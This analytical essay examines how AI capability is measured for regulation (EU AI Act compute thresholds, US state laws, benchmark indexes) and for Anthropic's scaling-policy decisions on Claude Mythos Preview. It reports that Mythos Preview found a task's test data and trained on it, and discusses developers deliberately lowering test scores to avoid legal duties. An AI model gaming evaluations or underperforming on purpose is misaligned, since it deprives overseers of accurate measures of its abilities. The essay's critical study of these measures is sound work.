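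Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to ask whether a measure captures what is important about the thing it measures, as well as whether its correlations look plausible. For well-being, this is partly a philosophical question. For an AI index, the answer depends on the decision it informs, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks would have to explain why success at mathematics should count towards the score. Evaluators could also write down in advance which results would make them change or abandon the index. For example, they might do so if two halves of the benchmark set ranked the leading models in clearly different orders, or if models trained by a new method did worse at real work than older models with the same score.

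## Partial measures in AI law

People who rely on a measure seldom say in advance how good it has to be, but EU law does set a standard of a kind. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, thresholds and benchmarks for classifying AI models should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk." These are three separate outcomes, so a measure could predict capability well and risk badly. The recital doesn't define "strong", and recitals help interpret a law but don't create duties. Critics can still use it to judge the measures in the AI Act.

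### How the EU classifies a model

A model first has to count as general-purpose, meaning it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a shortcut, Recital 98 provides that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained at large scale on a lot of data, should count as having significant generality.

Providers of some general-purpose models have extra duties because the models pose "systemic risk", such as a threat to public health or security that could spread widely. Under Article 51, which Prighter's *Chapter 5* reproduces, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", as judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model belongs because it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

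High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The 10^25 FLOP presumption uses a fixed number to approximate this moving standard. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

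When the Commission makes its own decision, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four, which are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the types of input and output. Springlex's *Annex XIII* lists the rest, which are benchmarks and other evaluations (including autonomy and access to tools), impact on the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. The annex assigns no weights, so it is closer to the tables of indicators that Bradburn and colleagues describe than to an index. This lets the Commission respond to an unusual model, but it makes the decision hard for a developer to predict.

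### The American thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set compute thresholds ten times as high as the EU's and add a condition about the developer's revenue.

| Law | Training compute | Who has the main duties | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The developer of any such model, unless it rebuts the presumption | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
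| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had no revenue condition. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. At that price $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the spending condition would have been the stricter of the two. The amount of computation a dollar buys also grows by a factor of about 1.35 each year. After three years $100 million would buy 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law would have covered fewer models even though no one had decided to narrow it.

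A revenue condition avoids that problem and makes sense as a way to spare small companies the paperwork, but it measures the developer's income rather than the model's capability. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model while its revenue stayed below $500 million.

Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and American compute thresholds represents only about a year and a half of growth.

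### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim also worked on the study by Erben and colleagues, one of six that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The Commission says the experts' work informed its guidelines for developers (European Commission, 2025), but the studies don't state the Commission's position.

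For most language models, a simple formula gives the training compute C:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it is trained on. For each parameter, processing a token takes about two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 7% more.

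The developer chooses N and D, so it can calculate C before training starts, whereas it can run benchmarks only once the model exists. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers first notify the regulator in the final weeks before training, when they commit computers to the run.

Regulators can check the training compute figure by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed that the chips actually reached. A cluster like the one Meta used, with 16,384 chips each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^26 in about six months if it ran at 40% of its top speed. A cloud company could make a rough estimate from its billing records without seeing the model. However, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU regulators would often need help from other governments.

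The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 sets of estimates. If one method gives 0.9 × 10^25 for a model and the other gives 1.26 × 10^25, only the second estimate is over the EU line. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean, which is 1.06 × 10^25. This uncertainty is modest for a line that separates models by factors of ten, but it matters for a model close to the line.

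The claim that compute is a "strong predictor" is more doubtful. Among 231 language models, those with larger training runs were clearly better at predicting text. But Erben and colleagues describe compute's correlation with average performance across many tasks as weak, and they don't consider it a reliable predictor for individual tasks. A regulator worried about one dangerous task would therefore learn little from the compute figure. The best argument for the compute threshold is that it gives early warning and that a developer can't lower the figure by having the model answer badly.

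### Errors in both directions

Two models from the benchmark trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues show how a compute threshold can go wrong. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters at each step and trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The trial used GPT-4o's score of 0.99 as an illustrative threshold.

| Model | Training compute | Over 10^25? | Benchmark score | Over 0.99? |
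| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |

Llama used more than 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scored far lower. If the benchmark threshold is the right one, the compute threshold wrongly includes Llama and excludes DeepSeek-V3. Two hand-picked examples don't show how common such errors are. To find out, a regulator would need compute figures for a large set of models, and many developers keep theirs secret.

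Better algorithms and data explain many of the missed models, since developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, can take especially little computation. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on the ADeLe ability scales. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 averaged 4.13, while Llama 3.1 405B averaged 3.73. A developer would have to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 119 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, several times as many tokens as Llama was trained on.

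A little extra training can also greatly improve a narrow skill. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after additional training that used about 2% of the original compute. Regulators should worry that the same could happen with a dangerous skill.

Models such as OpenAI's o1 get better answers by doing more computation while they work on a problem. A training threshold doesn't count that computation, and Erben and colleagues think it shouldn't, because whoever uses the model later decides how much to run. Leaving it out is reasonable when assigning duties to a developer, but two models with the same training compute can differ widely in what a determined user can get them to do.

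Wrongly included models are a growing problem too. Erben and colleagues think the EU's 10^25 threshold catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they recommend raising it to 10^26. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so a regulator could hardly use them to plan staffing. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time.

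Raising the threshold would free the regulator from examining models like Llama 3.1 405B, but it would leave models like DeepSeek-V3 even further below the threshold. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. Regulators have to keep raising it as training runs grow if they want to follow the frontier, but they have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve if they want to catch every model above a fixed level of capability. Eventually the lower threshold would also catch many old and weak models.

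The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in 2024, arguing that small models increasingly outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can still designate a small model individually. This reply holds as long as someone notices the model. Developers of models below the threshold have no duty to announce that they may have built something dangerous, so the Commission would have to test those models itself.

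The presumption works best as a screen, which a regulator follows with a closer look. In law, it also imposes duties on a developer whose model exceeds the threshold, unless the developer can rebut it. Erben and colleagues admit that rebutting it would be difficult before training, when there is no model to examine.

### What counts as training?

A compute total is hard to dispute only once everyone agrees what to count. AlphaGo Zero, which learned go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to work out each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting the games as well as the learning makes its total about 540 times higher. Erben and colleagues would count the games, because they depended on what the model had learned so far and would have been of little use to another model. As language models do more of their learning by trial and error, this choice will affect more of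 their totals.

They wouldn't count the computation used to generate general-purpose training text with another AI model, because developers can reuse that text for many models. This rule is defensible, but a developer could stay below the threshold by moving computation from training into data generation. Merging models can cause the opposite error. If a developer combines two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, although the merged model may be barely more capable than either.

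### A score from four benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed their four-benchmark formula so that regulators could measure capability more directly. A developer only has to enter the raw scores, because the weights already allow for the benchmarks' different spreads. DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.3% on MMLU-Pro, 55.1% on GPQA-diamond, 66.2% on MATH-level-5 and 88.4% on HumanEval:

2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

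The trial's own figure is 1.83, because Hobbhahn and colleagues rounded the weights for publication. Either way, the model is well above GPT-4o's 0.99.

DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 because it ran out of tokens, and that score was probably far too low. DeepSeek had made R1 by training V3's base model further in reasoning, so R1 was presumably at least as capable as V3. If so, its score was about 4.5 points too low, which is roughly the gap between the top model in the trial, OpenAI's o3-mini, and one of Mistral's smallest models.

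Other entries look wrong too. Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. This may be one of the missing results that the trial filled in with a statistical estimate. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a mock example with many known failures, and say a real version would need to be much more rigorous. By July 2025 they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic threshold than GPT-4o. They would also add tests of models working as agents on software and machine-learning tasks. The trial shows that regulators could calculate such a score, but not that this one works.

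#### Testing in steps

To save money, developers would test their models in steps. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next step would have minimums of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would go through the expensive agent tests and get a total score. These percentages are illustrative.

In the trial data, testing would stop after MMLU-Pro for 19 of the 33 models, none of which had a total above GPT-4o's. The first step saves a lot of testing without changing any outcome. But one of the 19 is DeepSeek-R1, which scored 49.9%. The first test would have cleared it before anyone looked at its other results and asked what had gone wrong.

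The steps also conflict with the formula, which lets strength in one subject make up for weakness in another. Suppose a specialised model scores 64% on MMLU-Pro and 100% on the other three benchmarks. Its total would be 3.96, higher than that of any model in the trial, yet the model would stop at the first step. A regulator should decide whether strengths can make up for weaknesses before adopting both rules.

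#### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changed when they altered the data. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
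| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed when setting the weights | 0.81 on average |

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That seems right for the ranking as a whole, which runs from models that could barely answer a question to the best of early 2025. It is less clear near the line, where the legal decision happens. If each benchmark has an independent random error of 2.5 points, the error in the total is:

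0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13

Mistral Large scored only 0.05 below GPT-4o, so a typical error could put it above GPT-4o. These tests also couldn't have exposed the problem with R1, because they measure the ranking's reliability, not its validity.

#### Developers who want a low score

Developers usually want high scores, but a low score on these tests would spare them legal duties. They might train a model to do badly on the tests or run them in a way that understates its ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect violations. They would also specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator got a much better result with the developer's stated method, the regulator's result would count.

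They also expect reputation to help, since customers may avoid a model with poor scores. This would work only if the developer had to publish the same results it gave the regulator. Hidden test questions would be a stronger safeguard, and the proposal allows them, but public benchmarks let developers check for themselves whether their models are over the threshold.

#### Updates every six months

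Hobbhahn and colleagues would review the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum score. Without regular updates, the best models would all end up within about half a point of each other, because the formula gives 4.39 to a model with 95% on all four tests and 4.90 to a perfect one.

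The rule for dropping benchmarks may be too slow. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended a subset of SWE-bench Verified. The full benchmark lost its value while the best scores were still well short of 100%, because tests were faulty and answers had leaked. A regulator would need to audit the questions as well as watch the scores.

Changing the benchmarks also changes the weights, so a score of 1.5 in January might not mean the same as 1.5 in July. The regulator would have to run enough of the same models on both sets of benchmarks to link the two scales, as Epoch AI does when it combines old and new benchmarks.

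### Deciding whether a model is general-purpose

Burden and colleagues address the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose under the Act. They start from 14 abilities and pick four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The regulator would either average a model's ADeLe levels across the four domains or count the domains in which its level passes a minimum.

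The results for the 15 models in the trial depended heavily on the choice of threshold but hardly at all on the choice of average. GPT-4o, for example, had an arithmetic mean of 3.90, a geometric mean of 3.87 and a harmonic mean of 3.84.

| Line | Models that pass with the arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

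Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 4.0 matches what people would intuitively call general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies. But GPT-4o falls just short of 4.0 in their own figures. A law that used this threshold would have exempted GPT-4o from every duty on general-purpose models, although hardly anyone would deny that it was one. By contrast, Recital 98's minimum of a billion parameters is too inclusive, since it would cover the smallest Llama model in the trial, which averaged 1.61.

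Requiring models to pass in one more domain also changed the status of several of them. Burden and colleagues suggest that passing in three of the four domains might be enough, because even the best models have occasional blind spots.

The finding about averages seems to contradict Fourati's work on the AGI Score, where a stricter average cut GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. The difference comes from how uneven the profiles are. Here are two invented models with the same arithmetic mean:

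| Levels in the four domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5, 4.2, 3.8, 3.5 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| 7, 6, 2, 1 | 4.00 | 3.03 | 2.21 |

When the levels are fairly close together, the geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean by about:

variance of the levels / (2 × arithmetic mean)

Doubling the spread therefore makes the gap about four times as large. The models in Burden and colleagues' trial had nearly even profiles, while GPT-5's scores in the ten domains of the AGI Score ran from 0 to 100.

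The even profiles partly result from Burden and colleagues' choice of domains. All four are things language models do when they read and answer questions. The study left out ten abilities, including memory, planning, navigation, and visual and auditory processing, and GPT-5 did badly on some of these in the AGI Score. The averaging rule was harmless for these models on these four domains, but a regulator can't assume it is harmless in general, because adding a domain such as memory could make it matter a great deal.

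### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would meet only part of the standard in Recital 111, which also mentions risk. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and that a model behind the frontier can still be good at helping with a cyberattack. The Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities makes the problem worse, because an older model can lose its status when the threshold rises, even though it can still do everything it could before. Its risk may have fallen if society has built better defences, as Erben and colleagues point out, but a capability score would not show that.

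Vanschoren would therefore add safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output or helps with a dangerous task. Whether a model counts as posing systemic risk would then depend on both its general capability and its harmful tendencies. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tests for manipulation and for loss of human control over AI are at an early stage. Many existing safety benchmarks cover only a narrow problem.

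Because thorough safety tests are expensive, Vanschoren would first give every model a cheap capability test and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that reached a minimum level of capability, or that developers intended for sensitive uses such as medicine, would get the full tests. This partly defeats the purpose of adding safety benchmarks, because a weak general model with special training in hacking could fall below the minimum and raise no concern in the quick check. Unless the developer declared a sensitive use, nobody would test it for hacking. A short test for each of the main dangers would close much of this gap, if someone could make such tests cheap enough.

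The number of users is a different kind of risk indicator, since wide use can make a fairly ordinary model important. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. This hardly matters in one conversation but could shift public opinion over millions. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues consider such harms less severe than a catastrophe caused by a very capable model, but almost certain to be happening already.

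Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users. Röttger and colleagues would instead count the people who use a model each month, and suggest that reach might become relevant to systemic risk only at millions of users. They reject easier proxies such as downloads, search traffic and news coverage, which can't show how many people in the EU use a particular model. Surveys have a similar weakness because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

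Companies that offer the models already have most of this information, but they can't see everyone who uses a model through another company's app. If a business buys access to a model and builds an app with a million users, the seller counts one customer. Röttger and colleagues would therefore also ask the app's owner to report, if it had enough users, and add the figures together. They expect only a small effect from counting some people twice.

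A classification based on users would impose some duties that don't fit the risk. Protecting a model's parameters from theft makes sense if the model could help someone build a weapon, but it does nothing about a political bias that reaches millions of people through ordinary use. Röttger and colleagues think most of the duties are general enough to apply to both kinds of risk, and a developer could, for example, include tests for bias in its risk report. The draft code of practice they examined, which sets out how developers can meet their duties, treated risks like political bias as secondary.

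## Capability indexes in AI developers' safety decisions

Some AI developers also set thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has one for models that automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation speeds up AI progress enough to fit roughly two years of it into one. The company worries about a feedback loop in which models help build better models, which then help even more.

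In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed this threshold. The company's older tests were research tasks that could rule a model out, since a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up research much. On every task Anthropic reported, Mythos Preview reached the level that the company equates with eight hours of human work. It also reached the 40-hour level on two of the three tasks that had one. In one task the model found the marker's test data and trained on it, so the company discarded those attempts. The tasks could no longer rule the model out, but passing them didn't prove that it could do a researcher's job. The company therefore also looked at whether its models were improving faster than before.

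### The bend in the trend

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted the scores of its record-setting models against time, chose a break point, and fitted one straight line before the break and another after. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that the index was rising twice as fast after the break as before it.

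Anthropic tried a break point at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, to 4.3, with the break at Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was the only model after the Opus 4.6 break, so the second slope depended on its score and release date alone. It came out about two months after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had announced it a month later with the same score, the gain would have been spread over three months and the ratio would have fallen to about 2.9.

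One model's score also isn't enough to tell whether progress has permanently sped up or jumped once. Either would put the latest score above the earlier trend, so telling them apart requires scores from later models.

### Why Anthropic judged the threshold not crossed

All three ratios showed a faster rise. A ratio of 2 would mean two years of progress in one. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The policy is about acceleration caused by AI, and the index can't identify causes. The company gave four reasons for thinking AI hadn't caused the faster rise.

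Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said they had made those advances without much help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It shared some of those details with outside reviewers.

The index also has a serious limitation as a safety measure, because even a perfect index would show a model's effect on research only once the next models were ready. Any speedup from AI in the work on Mythos Preview, for example, would have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview didn't exist yet.

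Anthropic's third reason was that progress doesn't speed up as much as staff do, because experiments also need computing power. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, and the company thought that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to research output raised to a power *a*. Then 40^*a* = 2, which makes *a* about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. If *a* were 0.4, the factor would be about 1.7, and at 0.5 it would be 2. The conclusion depends heavily on this exponent, which is hard to estimate. It also relies on staff's impressions of their own productivity, and software developers' impressions of theirs were badly wrong in METR's trial.

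Finally, staff had made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research result. The company followed up and found that the model's contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. It acknowledged a selection effect, because it had investigated only the positive claims.

The main reason, separate from these four, was that Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but didn't hold one.

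The company also published examples of the model's mistakes. When a user asked whether an Anthropic programming interface would accept two user messages in a row, the model confidently gave two contradictory answers. It ran the simple test that settled the question only after the user suggested it. In another case, it reran identical code in about 160 more experiments to get a better timing by chance. It then recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes put the stable median at about 7.58. A good researcher would know not to do this. But a few examples chosen to show weaknesses can't establish how often those weaknesses occur, or rule out that a model with them speeds up research in other ways.

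Anthropic uses the index as a screen. If the trend doesn't bend, the company assumes that AI isn't accelerating progress, and if it does bend, the company looks for the cause. But AI can accelerate progress without bending the trend. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its use of AI had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If progress from other sources had slowed by half and AI had made up the difference, the trend would still be straight, even though progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

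### Does a point on the index always mean the same gain?

Even if the cause were clear, the ratio of slopes would still depend on the assumption that a point gained at the top of the index is worth as much as a point gained lower down. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this is not true of any current measure of AI capability. The size of the gap between two scores depends largely on the method used to calculate them.

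To see how much this matters, let x be a model's index score and f(x) its true ability, where f rises with x but has an unknown shape. The slope of f, written f′, is the amount of ability that one more point is worth. Then:

ratio of slopes in ability = ratio of slopes on the index × (f′ after the break / f′ before it)

Changing the zero or the unit of the index has no effect on this, but stretching the scale unevenly does. Anthropic's lowest ratio is 1.86. With that ratio, ability sped up by a factor of 2 if a point after the break is worth 7.5% more than a point before it, and didn't speed up at all if it is worth 46% less. Nobody knows the value of a point accurately enough to distinguish these cases.

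The intervals on Epoch's index come from its S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 adds 2.0 units, and going from 88% to 98% adds another 1.9. If the curve were a straight line that stopped at 0% and 100%, the first gain would add almost four times as much as the second. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that Epoch's researchers tried such a line and found that it fitted the data about as well, with both versions explaining 86% to 87% of the variance.

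The choice of curve matters most for a model that scores near the top of many benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledged that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the error bars on the model's score.

The same progress can look very different on other measures. METR's time horizon grows roughly exponentially as the index rises linearly. Suppose each gain of 10 points doubles the horizon, so that three models at 100, 110 and 120 points have horizons of one, two and four hours. The second step is then twice as large as the first in hours, though the two are equal on the index. Treating hours as a literal measure of ability also gives strange results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that single upgrade would count for more than all earlier progress in AI put together.

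### Can an imperfect scale still reveal a change?

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic's use of the index. The company wanted to know whether its trend had changed, and a consistent scale can show that even if its steps are unequal. A smoothly distorted scale would turn steady progress into a gentle curve, whereas Anthropic saw a fairly straight line followed by a sudden rise. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* itself accepts that changing the S-shaped curve would leave the broad picture much the same. Anthropic also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time.

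This defence works against smooth distortion but not against a change in the tests. If evaluators add many hard coding benchmarks, the index measures coding more heavily at the top of its range, and a new model especially good at coding will rise above the old trend. The critique suggests that this may already have happened. The public index began rising faster in mid-2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length. Around the same time, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where these models excel. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. As the critique says, this evidence is far from conclusive, because the models may really have improved faster.

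Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It produced its error bars by calculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much a score depends on individual tests, but not how much it would change if the whole collection had been chosen differently. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the public ones, so a comparison between Claude and another company's models would be especially unreliable. This matters less for the slope ratio, which uses only Claude models.

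The bend was therefore a good reason to investigate, but it did not measure whether progress had doubled, which is the threshold's criterion.

### What later models showed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. The system card for Opus 4.7 put the model 1.0 point above the earlier trend line, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress at the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributed the jump to Mythos Preview's larger size. If that is right, there was no reason to expect another jump until Anthropic increased the size again. Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show much about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research.

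By September, Anthropic considered the jump a one-time event that had shifted the trend line upwards. Its figures support this. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 159.5, and Mythos 5.1, released 12 weeks later, scored 162.0, a gain of 2.5 points. At the old rate, the gain would have been about 3 points. At 4.3 times that rate, it would have been about 13.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the scores even though each has a 95% interval about 10 points wide. At 1.86 times the old rate, it would have been just under 6 points, which is still consistent with them.

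Scores for the same model also changed over time. In July, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1 and Mythos 5 at 161.3. In September, after updating the data, it scored them at 160.7 and 159.5. Both drops were larger than the 0.8-point gap between the two models in July.

One way to measure a model's lead is to see how long other models take to catch up. This requires only that the index rank models correctly, not that its steps be equal in size. In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier set by Mythos Preview. In July, Opus 5 had the highest score the company had recorded, by a small margin. The Opus models therefore took between seven weeks and four months to reach Mythos Preview's level. This result comes too late for a release decision, but it can show whether earlier estimates were accurate.

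### A separate index for cyberattacks

Two months after the release of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, using a modified version of Epoch's usual method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

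An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch's index mostly measures exploit writing. Epoch found no good benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard for the best models, so it looked at real discoveries instead. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had access to Mythos Preview through a programme with up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

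Epoch AI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A fair test of how well models find flaws would give old and new models the same budget on the same code.

Anthropic's general index showed that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. The model's lead of about five months on that index is within Epoch's interval for cyberattacks, though the two trends cover different sets of models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the general score would have been the same if the extra ability had been in law or chemistry, and it couldn't have distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them.

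Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are a clearer example, because their general scores were almost identical. Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained Opus 5 for cybersecurity.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's general index, July 2026 | 162.1 | 161.3 |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench, a test using flaws in Chrome's code | 99 | 132 |
| Share of OSS-Fuzz targets with at least a crash | 79.4% | 80% |
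| OSS-Fuzz targets with a full exploit | 4 | 13 |

On OSS-Fuzz, a test on open-source software, the two models were equally good at finding weaknesses, but Mythos 5 was better at turning them into attacks. A regulator who saw only the general index would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

### Which decisions rest on which measures

Anthropic based its biggest decision about Mythos Preview on evidence from one domain, cybersecurity. It withheld the model from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company stated that its scaling policy hadn't required it to do so.

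Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its most capable models in two forms. It described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model with different safeguards. Fable is for everyone and blocks dangerous tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for trusted partners. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the same arrangement. A general capability score can't guide the choice between the two forms, because both have the same underlying abilities.

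To assess the risk of biological weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who work with the model and look for serious weaknesses in its plans. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It considered automated tests necessary but not sufficient, since they may miss how general improvements in a model affect real research.

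OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish results on cyber tests, some of which Epoch AI used in its index. OpenAI's system cards include simulated attacks on whole networks, and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro gives a score of 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test on which Mythos 5 later scored 36.7%. Epoch confirmed with the firm that built this test that the companies' figures are comparable. On one set of hacking challenges, however, OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would score about 93%. The rule makes sense for a threat in which attackers can keep trying, but the result isn't comparable with a success rate for single attempts.

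Domain tests can also be too easy or too narrow. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, so the test could no longer measure improvement. In a test on the Firefox browser, almost all of its successful attacks used the same two bugs. Anthropic ran a second version without those bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

General comparisons of capability still help developers decide how closely to examine a model. Anthropic's policy requires a new discussion of risk when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, the company also assumed that Opus 5 passed the same thresholds as Mythos and no others, because the two models were about equally capable. The assumption saves work, but it is safe only if the new model isn't stronger than the old one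 in any dangerous domain, which a general score can't show.

Mowshowitz complained that the old tests for automated research no longer worked and that Anthropic was going "on vibes". The criticism has some force, since Anthropic still considers its staff's experience the most important evidence on whether a model could replace them, and keeps many of its measures of acceleration secret. The dispute continued in November. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to METR's outside assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to Anthropic's account of the risk from automated research.

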